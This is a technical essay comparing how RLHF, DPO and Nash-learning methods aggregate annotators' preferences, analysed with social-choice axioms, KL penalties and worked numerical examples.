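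The entropy of the Llama model's responses fell from 1.05 under ordinary RLHF to 0.79 at β = 1 with the best threshold, even though the method is supposed to spread probability more widely. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model on responses the reference model already favours. The experiments show a better match on pairs of responses, but they don't show that users would see a wider range of answers.

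Slocum and colleagues take a different approach, which they call Soft Preference Learning. It splits the KL penalty into its entropy term and its reference-model term and weights them separately. With α as the weight on entropy and β as the weight on staying near the reference model, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy nearly matches annotators' split between two outputs, whatever the reference model prefers. If 60% of annotators prefer the output that the reference model already favours by two to one, this policy produces it about 62% of the time, compared with 75% for the KL penalty at β = 1.

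For the five annotators, however, the same setting gives 0.399 to a, 0.505 to b and 0.096 to c. The majority's favourite, a, gains a lot compared with the 9% it gets from ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1, but c, which everyone likes less than b, is back to nearly its original 10%. This is because the entropy term rewards any variety, including variety that no annotator wants.

Slocum and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Quality fell when α was large, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1, where the policy still exaggerates the majority's preference. They compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The DPO model kept reusing the same name and family relationship in short stories about a doctor. Doubling α relative to β made the stories more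 varied and damaged the writing less than raising the sampling temperature did.

Loss of variety remains an open problem in 2026, and β is only part of the cause. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) traces some of it to errors that accumulate over long training runs and degrade the model's target distribution. It also notes that entropy bonuses and KL constraints can make training unstable or limit how much the reward improves.

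### Matching against Condorcet consistency

If 60% of annotators prefer y to z, matching requires the policy to return y 60% of the time, while Condorcet consistency requires it to return y every time, so no policy can satisfy both. Kim and colleagues show that the conflict remains under their weaker proportionality condition, which requires only that each response's probability be at least some positive fraction of the share of annotators who want it. When 51% want y and 49% want z, Condorcet consistency gives z zero probability, which violates that condition.

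The underlying disagreement is about what a majority is entitled to decide. Someone choosing a single policy for everyone, such as whether a model should refuse a certain request, has good reason to let the majority decide, because a model that refuses at random 40% of the time may satisfy nobody. There is less reason to do so for film recommendations, since different users can get different films. The usual objective applies one value of β to both kinds of prompt, which seems hard to defend on either view.

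Kim and colleagues propose a rule with a parameter s that adjusts the balance between the two aims. For each output they compute u, its lowest win rate against any single rival, which is an upper limit on the share of annotators who rank it first. The policy then gives each output a probability proportional to u·exp(s·u), so a larger s favors outputs with higher u more strongly. For the five annotators, u is 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0 for c, which loses every comparison with b. At s = 0 the policy returns a 60% of the time, b 40% of the time and never c. At s = 10 it returns a about 92% of the time and b about 8%, and as s grows without limit the probability of a approaches 1.

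So sharpening this rule leads to the Condorcet winner, and sharpening RLHF leads to the Borda winner. Adjusting the sharpness doesn't remove the conflict between proportionality and win rate. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, going from the least sharp setting to the sharpest raised the policy's win rate against random choice from 0.60 to 0.78, but lowered the smallest ratio of a film's probability to its first-choice share from 0.49 to 0. When Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to choose among ten colours for 1,000 simulated annotators, even the most proportional setting reached a ratio of only 0.09. DPO's ratio was zero to four decimal places, but its win rate against the untrained model was 0.86, compared with 0.62 for the most proportional setting.

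Another family of methods trains the policy as the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the annotators' votes, usually with its own KL penalty. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that a broad class of payoffs makes such a game Condorcet-consistent, but that no smooth payoff computed from the pairwise shares can guarantee exact matching, even if the annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

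### Small changes in opinion

The penalty's main benefit is that it limits how much small changes in the reward can change the policy. If no output's reward changes by more than δ, then exp(r/β) changes by a factor of at most exp(δ/β) for each output. Z is an average of these terms, so it changes by at most the same factor, and any output's probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2δ/β). For a reward error of δ = 0.1, this limit is 1.22 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.1.

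Suppose support for one of two outputs rises from 49% to 51%, with a uniform reference model. At β = 1, the output's probability also rises from 49% to 51%. At β = 0.1 it rises from 40% to 60%, and at β = 0.01 from 2% to 98%. The change is smooth in every case, but at the bottom of the range that Slocum and colleagues report, it is almost as abrupt as the complete flip with no penalty.

The formula for the policy is also well known in differential privacy, the study of how to publish results computed from people's data without revealing much about any one person. A procedure is differentially private if changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. A standard way to achieve this is the exponential mechanism, introduced by Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar in 2007. It scores each option and draws one at random, with probability proportional to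 a base weight times the exponential of a multiple of the score. A policy trained with a KL penalty chooses its outputs in the same way, with the reference model's probabilities as the base weights and 1/β as the multiple.

To turn this into a guarantee, we need to know how much one person can change the scores. Suppose the reward is the Borda score, averaged over n equally weighted annotators. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies policies of this kind, in which the reward is a win rate.

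An annotator's own score for an output is the share of other outputs she ranks below it, which lies between 0 and 1. If she changes her ballot, her score for any output changes by at most 1, so the average changes by at most 1/n. Putting δ = 1/n into the earlier bound shows that her change multiplies any output's probability by at most

exp(2/(nβ))

and at least the inverse of that. With 1,000 annotators and β = 0.1, the factor is exp(0.02), or about 1.02. The bound is nearly tight. If almost all the probability is on one output, an annotator who moves that output from first place to last and an unlikely one from last to first multiplies the unlikely one's probability by almost this factor.

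### How little a lie can gain

This bound also limits how much an annotator can gain by lying. For any set of outputs, her ballot changes the total weight inside the set, and the total weight outside it, by a factor of at most exp(1/(nβ)) each. The odds of landing in the set therefore change by a factor of at most exp(2/(nβ)). This changes the set's probability by at most about 1/(2nβ), with the largest change when the probability starts near one half. If the annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1, her expected utility can't rise by more than this either. For 1,000 annotators and β = 0.1, she can gain at most 0.005.

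A rule with such a limit is approximately strategy-proof. This avoids Gibbard's theorem, under which a rule that is exactly strategy-proof and never returns a dominated output must be a mixture of dictatorships. Wojtowicz and colleagues require exact strategy-proofness, and their main example of a strategy-proof alignment rule is random dictatorship. The softmax policy leaves a small incentive to lie and a small probability of dominated outputs, but it can take account of compromises that nobody ranks first.

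A larger electorate eases this trade-off, because the limit on the possible gain depends only on the product nβ. A developer with 100,000 annotators could lower β to 0.01 and still hold the possible gain to 0.0005. Lowering β also brings the policy closer to the best available score. The trained policy must do at least as well on the training objective as a policy that always returns the best output, so its average score falls short of the best by at most β·log(1/π_ref(best)). For an output with a reference probability of 30%, that is 0.12 at β = 0.1. The limit is uninformative for a single long response, whose reference probability may be below one in a billion billion, but the same argument applies to the combined reference probability of all equally good wordings of an answer.

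The guarantee is weaker than it might seem, because an annotator gains little from lying only in the sense that her ballot has little effect, honest or not. Groups have much more influence. If 100 of the 1,000 annotators change their ballots together, the odds can change by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and a probability can move by as much as 46 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues therefore look at groups instead of individuals. Their axiom caps the probability that a group can obtain for its favourite output by misreporting its preferences, and the cap rises with the group's share of the population. Unregularised RLHF violates the axiom however loosely the cap is set. In the film data, a group that misreported raised its favourite's probability by 0.061 on average under RLHF, and by less than 0.001 under Kim and colleagues' own rule at a moderate sharpness.

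The number n counts the annotators whose comparisons affect the rewards at this prompt, so it can also be much smaller than the workforce, and many developers collect only one label per pair. If one person supplies 5% of the comparisons, 0.05 replaces 1/n, and at β = 0.1 the factor is exp(1), about 2.7. With five annotators at β = 0.1, the limit on the gain is 0.76, which rules out very little.

### Why Bradley–Terry rewards need a separate argument

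Standard RLHF uses a reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model rather than the Borda score. Both put outputs in the same order, but the reward stretches the gaps between Borda scores without limit. Halpern and colleagues explain that an output's Borda score is its average predicted win rate, which levels off as the reward grows. Near unanimity, a tiny change in the score therefore requires a large change in the reward.

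If 999 of 1,000 annotators prefer output y to output z, the fitted reward gap is log 999, about 6.9. If one of the 999 switches to z, the gap falls to log 499, about 6.2. That switch halves the trained model's odds of y against z at β = 1 and divides them by about a thousand at β = 0.1. With Borda rewards, it would change the odds by at most 0.2% at β = 1.

This often makes no visible difference, because z remains very unlikely under both ballots. It can matter a great deal if the reference model is much more likely to write z than y. A difference of twenty words in length could easily make z 700 times as likely as y. At that ratio and β = 1, the policy returns y 59% of the time when one of the thousand annotators dissents and 42% when two do.

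Even when opinion is evenly divided, the Bradley–Terry gap changes twice as much as the Borda gap, so one annotator can change the odds by a factor of about exp(4/(nβ)). That would be tolerable, but no fixed limit on one annotator's influence holds for every electorate.

Vojnović illustrates the effect of such limits with a network of three models that learn from one another. The central model has a quarter of the total influence and a reward gap of 6 in favour of its preferred response. The other two models share the remaining three quarters, and each has a gap of 1 in favour of the other response. If the rule adds up rewards weighted by influence, the central model's response wins by 1.5 to 0.75. If the rule uses win rates, a strong preference can count for no more than a sure win, and the other response wins.

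A developer can restore a limit on one annotator's influence by penalising large rewards during the fit. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the penalised rewards are the unique solution to a set of equations in the outputs' average win rates, so they are always finite. With two outputs and a penalty of half the sum of the squared rewards, one annotator can change the reward gap by at most 2/n, so the factor of exp(2/(nβ)) applies again. The limit is looser with more outputs. The penalty also shrinks the reward gaps between good and bad outputs, which is why it more than doubled c's probability for the original five annotators.

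## What changes when the method aims at a lottery from the start?

RLHF produces its lottery indirectly, by first learning a score for each output. Another family of methods skips the scores and trains the policy to win votes against other policies. In the five-annotator example, these methods move the policy towards a, the Condorcet winner, while RLHF moves it towards b.

### A contest between lotteries

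Let M(y, z) be the majority margin of y over z, the share of annotators who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. Among the five annotators, M(a, b) and M(a, c) are both 0.2 and M(b, c) is 1. Now imagine a game in which two players each name an output, and the first player receives the margin of her output over the other's. The players may randomise, so each really chooses a lottery. If the first plays p and the second plays q, the first expects

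Σ_y Σ_z p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z)

A lottery p is maximal if this sum is nonnegative for every q the opponent can play. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists.

For the five annotators, the only maximal lottery always returns output a, because a beats both rivals. The same holds for any Condorcet winner. Without one, a maximal lottery can mix several outputs. Suppose three annotators rank the outputs a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Any fixed choice loses to some rival, but choosing each output with probability one third gives an expected margin of zero against every output, and no other lottery does.

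Brandl and Brandt credit the general rule to Peter Fishburn in 1984, and a version that uses only the winner of each contest, not the margin, to Germain Kreweras in 1965. Machine learning researchers later arrived at the same lottery and called it the von Neumann winner. It requires only pairwise votes from annotators, and it is always unique when the number of voters is odd and their rankings are strict.

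### Why voting theorists single it out

Maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency, the requirement that a lottery chosen by two separate groups also be chosen by the merged group. This holds because a lottery that never has a negative expected margin in either group can't have one when the two groups' votes are added together.

Rules that must name winners outright cannot satisfy both population consistency and Condorcet consistency, and the five annotators help show why. If six more join them, two with each of the rankings a, c, b; c, b, a; and b, a, c, the six newcomers form a perfect cycle. A rule that treats outputs alike must declare all three tied for that group, and it must choose a for the original five. Since a is a winner in both groups, population consistency requires a to be among the winners for all eleven. But b now beats a by six votes to five and c by seven to four,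 so Condorcet consistency requires b alone. Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict because they give the six an even draw and the five a for certain. Population consistency does not constrain the result for the merged group when the two lotteries differ, so b can win.

Composition consistency extends cloning consistency by also constraining how near-copies share their probability. If b comes in two wordings that every annotator ranks next to each other, the rule must divide b's total probability between them in the same proportions as if they were the only options. In the three-person cycle, the two wordings of b together still get one third of the probability, and all of it goes to the wording that most annotators prefer.

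Brandl and Brandt prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule satisfying both population consistency and composition consistency, given some mild background conditions. For example, duplicating the whole electorate must change nothing, and whenever the rule returns several lotteries, some single extra voter must be able to settle the choice. An earlier proof from 2016 described electorates only by the fraction of voters with each ranking, while the 2026 version works with finite numbers of voters. Both properties are needed for the result. Random dictatorship satisfies population consistency but violates composition consistency, because it divides probability between two near-copies using only the preferences of voters who rank the pair first. Replacing each margin by its cube preserves composition consistency but violates population consistency.

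The theorem also requires infinitely many possible alternatives. If the number is finite and at least five, some other rule also has both properties, although Brandl and Brandt report that the lotteries such rules return must be approximately maximal. This limitation matters little in practice, since a prompt has an enormous number of possible responses.

Maximal lotteries are also efficient. Suppose switching from p to q made some annotator better off and nobody worse off, in the sense of stochastic dominance. A draw from q would then beat a draw from p more often than it lost for the annotator who gained, and at least as often as it lost for everyone else. So q would have a positive expected margin over p, and p could not be maximal. Therefore c, which everyone likes less than b, gets no probability.

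They are not strategy-proof, as Gibbard's theorem implies. In the three-person cycle, the annotator who ranks a, b, c can report b, a, c. That makes b the Condorcet winner, so she gets her second choice for certain instead of an even draw among all three. If a is worth 1 to her and c is worth 0, she gains whenever b is worth more than one half.

### Training a model towards the lottery

Munos and colleagues turned this game into a training method, Nash learning from human feedback. The developer fits a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The developer can initialize this model from a language model's judgments of which response is better, then refine it with human comparisons. Because the preference model doesn't score each response separately, it can represent a cycle.

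The policy is then trained to solve

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where P(π beats π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Each share P(y ≻ z) is one half plus half the margin M(y, z), and rescaling the payoffs this way leaves the best strategies unchanged. The solution is therefore a maximal lottery, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* also points out. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this still holds when some people are indifferent, provided that they pick at random in those cases.

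Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on a task small enough to have a known answer. The prompt asked for a favourite colour among red, blue and green. To build a dataset, they drew a person from a simulated population and two of the colours 2,048 times, each time recording which colour the person preferred. They then took three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, in the version that had not been instruction-tuned. They trained one as the reward model, another on that reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the third with self-play preference optimisation, an algorithm from the same family as Nash learning.

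On the population of the five-person example, the reward-trained model almost always returned the colour that corresponds to b, and the self-play model almost always returned the Condorcet winner. When the colour that corresponds to c was removed, the reward-trained model switched to the Condorcet winner, and the self-play model continued to return it. On the three-person cycle, the self-play model returned each colour about a third of the time. The reward-trained model returned green every time, although nothing in the population favours green.

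The cause is sampling noise. With about 683 comparisons per pair, chance alone would typically leave a gap of about 0.06 between two colours' fitted rewards. A gap that size changes the odds by 6% at β = 1 and by a factor of about 400 at β = 0.01. So the negligible penalty contributed as much to the arbitrary winner as the reward model did. But a stronger penalty would not have produced an even split, because it would have kept the model near the colour preferences it had before training.

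I would put less weight on the result about removing a colour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues present it as evidence of independence from irrelevant alternatives, but it depends on a Condorcet winner existing. In the cycle, a and b each get a third of the probability. If c is removed, a beats b by two votes to one and gets all of it.

### Adding the KL penalty

A real system also has a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With strength τ, each player in the game now pays for its own distance, and the payoff to π is

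P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Hold the opponent π′ fixed. The last term no longer matters, and what remains is the ordinary RLHF objective with P(y beats π′) as the reward and τ as the penalty strength. Its solution is the closed form again. In equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π) / τ)

The policy appears on both sides of the formula, because each output's reward is its win rate against the policy. We can still find the solution for the five annotators by repeated substitution. We start from the reference model, with 60% a, 30% b and 10% c. Against it, a wins 54% of the time, b 49% and c 29%. At τ = 0.1, putting these win rates into the formula gives probabilities of 0.759, 0.230 and 0.010. Doing the same with the win rates against that new policy gives 0.824, 0.160 and 0.016, and after a few more rounds the probabilities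 settle at about 0.812, 0.166 and 0.022.

Repeated substitution doesn't always converge. For the three-person cycle with a uniform reference model, the policies spiral away from the even split when τ is below about 0.096. Older methods for such games average all past policies to handle this, which would mean storing many copies of a large model. Munos and colleagues instead train against a mixture of the current and initial policies in their algorithm, Nash-MD, and prove that its final policy converges to the penalised equilibrium in the idealised setting.

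| τ | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.294 | 0.081 |
| 0.25 | 0.697 | 0.256 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.166 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.920 | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| towards 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A weaker penalty raises a's probability here, whereas in RLHF it lowered it. But the axioms don't hold exactly at any positive τ, because the Condorcet winner gets less than probability one and the dominated output c gets more than zero. The size of the violation depends on the size of the majority. Between two outputs, the penalised odds are the reference odds times exp((p − ½)/τ), where p is the share who prefer the first. If the reference model gives both outputs equal probability, the choice of a 60% majority is produced 99% of the time at τ ≈ 0.022, and a 51% majority needs τ ≈ 0.0022 for the same result.

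The Condorcet winner may not even be the most likely output. Output a's win rate against the policy exceeds b's by 0.1 − 0.5·π(c), so training favours b over a whenever the policy produces c more than a fifth of the time. With a uniform reference model, b is the most likely output at every τ above about 0.43, and at τ = 1 the equilibrium probabilities are 0.359 for a, 0.372 for b and 0.270 for c. A very strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, so an output's win rate against the policy is almost its Borda score against the reference model's outputs. Nash learning then pushes the model in the same direction as a Borda count, and its advantage over RLHF appears only once the penalty is weak enough for c to become rare.

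Luce's condition fails too, if the developer retrains after changing the menu. With c available, the odds of a over b at τ = 0.1 are 4.9 to 1. If the developer removes c and finds the equilibrium again, the odds rise to 5.4 to 1. This change is small compared with the one in RLHF, where dropping c before collecting comparisons raised the odds from 1.47 to 3 at β = 1.

A weaker guarantee replaces Condorcet consistency. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another policy π′. Writing this out and dropping a term that can only help gives

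P(π′ beats π) ≤ ½ + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

So no policy close to the reference model can beat the trained one by much. By this bound, a policy that always answers a can win at most 55% of the time against the policy at τ = 0.1, and it wins 51.9%.

The condition that training should raise the odds of a unanimously preferred output also holds at every τ. If everyone prefers y to z, then y does at least as well as z against every other output and beats z directly, so their win rates differ by at least half of π(y) + π(z). This bound is tiny for two long responses that the model rarely writes, so the annotators' agreement about them may barely affect training.

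### When opinion changes slightly

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive to the mix of annotators than RLHF is. Their example has three types of annotator and three outputs. Each type has one strong preference and is otherwise indifferent, and the strong preferences form a cycle. If the types are almost equally common and there is no penalty, the equilibrium gives each output about a third of the probability and moves smoothly as the mix changes, while RLHF jumps from one output to another.

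That depends on the cycle. With only two outputs, the maximal lottery is a majority vote. When support for y rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, the probability of y jumps from zero to one, as it would under unpenalised RLHF. At exactly 50%, every lottery is maximal, and the theory doesn't determine which one to use.

A penalty fixes both problems. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* proves that, with a suitably curved penalty, the equilibrium is unique, and that when the payoffs change, it moves by at most the size of that change divided by a constant that measures the curvature. The result assumes a penalty that is smooth even where a probability reaches zero, such as a sum of squares. KL is not smooth there because its slope becomes infinite, but a similar argument works for it.

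Let π be the penalised equilibrium for shares P, and ρ the equilibrium for slightly different shares P′, with the same reference model. Take the logarithm of the fixed-point formula for each and subtract. Then multiply the result, output by output, by π(y) − ρ(y) and add up. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π). On the right, the part that involves only the difference between the two policies cancels, because P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) always add up to one. What remains is at most δ/τ times the sum of |π(y) − ρ(y)|, where δ is the largest change in any pairwise share. Pinsker's inequality says that the left side is at least the square of that same sum. Dividing through gives

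½ · Σ_y |π(y) − ρ(y)| ≤ δ / (2τ)

The left side is the total probability that moves from some outputs to others. If δ is zero, nothing moves, so the equilibrium is unique. When support for y rises from 49% to 51%, the bound at τ = 0.1 is 10 percentage points. With a uniform reference model, the probability of y rises by 5 points, from 47.5% to 52.5%.

One annotator among n equally weighted ones can change a pairwise share by at most 1/n, so she can move at most 1/(2nτ) of the probability. RLHF trained on Borda scores has the same limit on manipulation. The limit needs no cap on the rewards, because a win rate can't exceed one. The penalised game also removes most of the incentive for the lie that worked well against RLHF. If one of the three majority annotators reports a, c, b instead of a, b, c, the probability of a at τ = 0.1 falls from 0.812 to 0.807, so she gets slightly less of her favourite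 output and more of her worst.

As τ falls towards zero, the policy approaches the maximal lottery closest to the reference model in KL divergence. In that limit the reference model acts as a tie-breaker, a far smaller role than it has at τ = 1. But it still matters a great deal at τ = 0.1. If annotators form the three-person cycle and the reference model produces a 60% of the time, b 30% and c 10%, the equilibrium is about 0.60, 0.17 and 0.22, far from the even split.

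Errors in estimating the annotators' preferences matter in the same way as real changes in opinion, and for a single prompt those errors can be large. *Context-dependent agent evaluation* studies lotteries over whole language models and estimates a separate lottery for each kind of prompt. On data from LM Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, the lottery for one group of English prompts gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. For English coding prompts, the estimated lottery gave all its probability to DeepSeek R1, whereas a lottery computed directly from that group's votes gave it 71%. Pooling the prompts would hide differences between groups. In the paper's simulations with three voters, penalty weights up to 0.01 made no significant difference to how well the estimated lottery did against its strongest opponent, and larger weights made it do slightly worse.

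This helps explain the claim in *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* that a penalty helps the von Neumann winner but doesn't fix the Borda rule. The paper treats this difference as a reason to prefer methods like Nash learning. The penalty can't help with every axiom, since it breaks exact Condorcet consistency and ex post efficiency, and it would also violate an independence condition that required constant odds. Uniqueness and stability are clear gains, but whether they are worth the losses depends on the penalty. At τ = 1 with a uniform reference model, the five annotators would still see b more often than a.

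### Shares and welfare

Majority contests ignore two things that people might care about: how many annotators lose, and how much they mind.

Maximal lotteries can give no probability to the output a 49% minority prefers, so they fail Kim and colleagues' population-proportional alignment. Kim and colleagues base their own rule on each output's lowest win rate, u. They describe the rule as Pareto efficient and monotone, meaning that more support for an output never lowers its probability. If everyone prefers some output y to z, then z's lowest win rate is zero, so z gets no probability at any sharpness s.

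The proportionality guarantee at s = 0 holds because u is never below the output's first-choice share. If U is the sum of all the u's, each output therefore gets a probability of at least 1/U times that share. A developer can compute U from the pairwise votes without knowing anyone's favourite. For the five annotators, U is 1, so each output's probability equals its first-choice share.

The result isn't always so good. Suppose half the annotators rank the outputs a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every contest is a tie, so u is one half for each output and U is 1.5. The rule gives each output a third, including b, which nobody ranks first. This may be a reasonable compromise if both groups like b almost as much as their favourites, but the votes don't measure how much they like it.

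Distortion measures how much average utility a lottery can lose when we know people's votes but not how strongly they feel. It is the best average utility that any output could achieve divided by the average utility of the lottery, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the votes. A ratio of 1 means no loss. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea in 2006, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang later applied it to AI alignment.

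Each of the five annotators is assigned a utility of 1 for her favourite output and 0 for her least favourite. The two unknowns are how much the three majority annotators like b and how much the other two like c, and the last column takes the worst case over both. The fifth column gives the highest win rate any rival policy can achieve against the lottery. The sixth gives the lower of the ratios of probability to first-choice share for a and b.

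| Method | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Best rival's win rate | Lowest ratio to first-choice share | Worst welfare ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.67 |
| Nash game, τ = 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 52% | 0.42 | 1.53 |
| Kim and colleagues' rule, s = 10 | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0 | 51% | 0.21 | 1.58 |
| Kim and colleagues' rule, s = 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 54% | 1.00 | 1.32 |
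| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.579 | 0.393 | 0.028 | 54% | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| RLHF, no penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 0 | 1.50 |

The maximal lottery does best against rivals and worst on welfare. If the three majority annotators like b almost as much as a, then b has an average utility of nearly 1 and a has 0.6, so a bare majority with hardly any preference overrules two people who care a lot. Always returning b fails in the opposite case, where the majority dislike b almost as much as c. Mixing a and b limits the loss in both cases. The lottery with the smallest worst-case loss returns a about 45% of the time and b about 55%, with a worst-case ratio of 1.22. RLHF at β = 1 does well in this table mostly because the reference model happened to start near a 60–40 split.

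Nash learning has a clearer welfare advantage when the comparison pool is badly chosen. In Gölz and colleagues' three-output example, a reward fitted mostly to comparisons with z led the policy to return y, although 97% of annotators prefer x. The Nash game uses direct comparisons between x and y, and x wins 71% of them. The equilibrium at τ = 0.1 returns x 89% of the time with the same reference model, which writes x and y equally often and almost never z. Its average utility is about 0.18, compared with 0.03 for always returning y and 0.19 for always returning x.

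This assumes that the preference model correctly predicts the result of that contest. Munos and colleagues say that a preference model essentially doesn't depend on which responses the developer chose to compare, which is true with unlimited data. But if z makes up 99% of the pool and x and y half a percent each, only one comparison in 20,000 is between x and y. With a realistic dataset, the preference model would have to estimate the result from comparisons with z, which is how the reward model went wrong.

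## Where can the axioms be checked when DPO trains no reward model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the annotators' comparisons, so it produces no reward model whose scores a tester could sort. However, the trained policy and the reference model it started from together determine a reward.

### From the Bradley–Terry loss to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, started from the closed form for the KL-penalised policy. Solved for the reward, it reads

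r(y) = β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Since log Z is the same for every output at a prompt, it cancels, and the loss for a comparison in which an annotator preferred y to z becomes

−log σ( β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β · log( π(z)/π_ref(z) ) )

The policy is now the only unknown. The developer computes each response's probability under the policy and the reference model, then adjusts the policy by gradient descent, without reinforcement learning. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the substitution assumes nothing about r, so it also holds for whatever reward truly describes the annotators' preferences.

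DPO's original justification assumed that the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly, which it doesn't for the five annotators. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that this assumption is unnecessary. Every reward has an optimal policy, and every policy that gives each output nonzero probability is optimal for some reward. A policy's DPO loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward for which it is optimal, so the policy with the lowest DPO loss is the one two-stage RLHF would produce from the best-fitting reward. The proof requires that the policy can represent any distribution over the outputs and that the best-fitting rewards are finite.

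Both conditions hold for the five annotators, three of whom rank the outputs a, b, c and two b, c, a. With the usual reference model (60% a, 30% b, 10% c) and β = 1, DPO therefore gives output a probability 0.579, b 0.393 and c 0.028, the same probabilities as RLHF. Gölz and colleagues use this equivalence to extend their results on lost welfare from RLHF to DPO.

### Two orders from one model

The quantity β·log(π/π_ref) is called the policy's implicit reward. It differs from the fitted reward only by a constant, here 0.035.

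| | a | b | c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | −0.035 | 0.270 | −1.276 | b, a, c |
| Policy probability | 0.579 | 0.393 | 0.028 | a, b, c |

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that, with enough data, DPO's implicit reward ranks outputs by their Borda scores against the comparison pool. This reward therefore satisfies the Pareto condition but fails the majority axiom, like any unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward.

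That makes "DPO satisfies Pareto" ambiguous. With the same five annotators and β = 1, suppose the reference model writes a 60% of the time, b 5% and c 35%. The implicit reward still ranks the outputs b, a, c, which respects the unanimous preference for b over c. But the policy's probabilities become 0.780 for a, 0.088 for b and 0.132 for c, so it produces c more often than b. Ex post efficiency fails with either reference model because c always keeps some probability. The claim that DPO satisfies Pareto is therefore true of the implicit reward, false if it means ex post efficiency, and true or false of the order of the probabilities depending on the reference model.

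Testers can also mix up the two orders. Some developers use DPO-trained models as reward models to score responses. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests how robust reward models are to perturbation, describes a convention of setting π_ref to 1 for every response when the reference model is unavailable. The score then depends on π alone. In the running example, this score ranks a first, and a tester who mistook it for the implicit reward would wrongly conclude that DPO had followed the majority.

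Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, including a policy halfway through training, and the untrained reference model is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere. This optimality therefore doesn't show that the implicit reward reflects the annotators. That depends on whether the fit succeeded. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) similarly notes that the implicit reward in its own method changes during training, so the correspondence between policy and reward doesn't mean that training maximised a fixed reward.

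Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat the difference between the two orders as a defect of DPO. A policy can reduce the DPO loss and still produce the rejected response more often than the preferred one, as long as it does so by a smaller factor than the reference model did. They conclude that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if RLHF's best policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

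That condition looks too strong. The closed form links rewards to probability ratios regardless of which response is more probable, and Azar and colleagues' proof doesn't use the condition. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first of two outputs, but the reference model writes the second nine times as often. At β = 1, RLHF and DPO both end up producing the first output 14% of the time. Yang and colleagues concede that RLHF's best policy also favours the less-liked response in such cases, but they consider this a legitimate trade-off against the KL penalty.

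There is still good reason to care about the order of the probabilities themselves. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint to the RLHF objective that pushes the policy to give the preferred response in each pair more probability than the rejected one. In voting terms, this applies the axiom to the policy instead of the implicit reward. The constraint could be very demanding for long text, because it would have to override the reference model's strong tendency to give shorter responses more probability.

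### When the best fit is not finite

In 1957 Lester Ford showed that the Bradley–Terry model has a single best fit with finite scores exactly when, for every split of the outputs into two groups, some output in each group has beaten some output in the other at least once. Equivalently, if an arrow runs from each output to every output it has beaten, it must be possible to get from any output to any other by following the arrows.

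For the five annotators, the arrows run from a to b, from b to c and, because two annotators prefer c to a, from c back to a. Because of that last arrow, c has a finite reward and 2.8% of the probability, although it never beats b. Gölz and colleagues use a simpler sufficient condition for a finite fit, that every output beats every other at least once. The fit is finite here even though that condition fails.

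If the two dissenters instead rank the outputs b, a, c, then c never wins and no finite reward fits the preferences best. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) prove this for a single unanimous pair in *Differential Voting*. In DPO the reward gap is a probability ratio, so the policy's probability for c goes to zero. This happens at β = 1 and also at β = 100, where the KL penalty should have kept the model almost unchanged. Azar and colleagues emphasise that the KL penalty becomes weaker as preferences come closer to unanimity.

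DPO then satisfies ex post efficiency exactly on this electorate, which no policy with finite rewards can do. But DPO gives the same result whether a thousand annotators rejected c or one annotator rejected it once.

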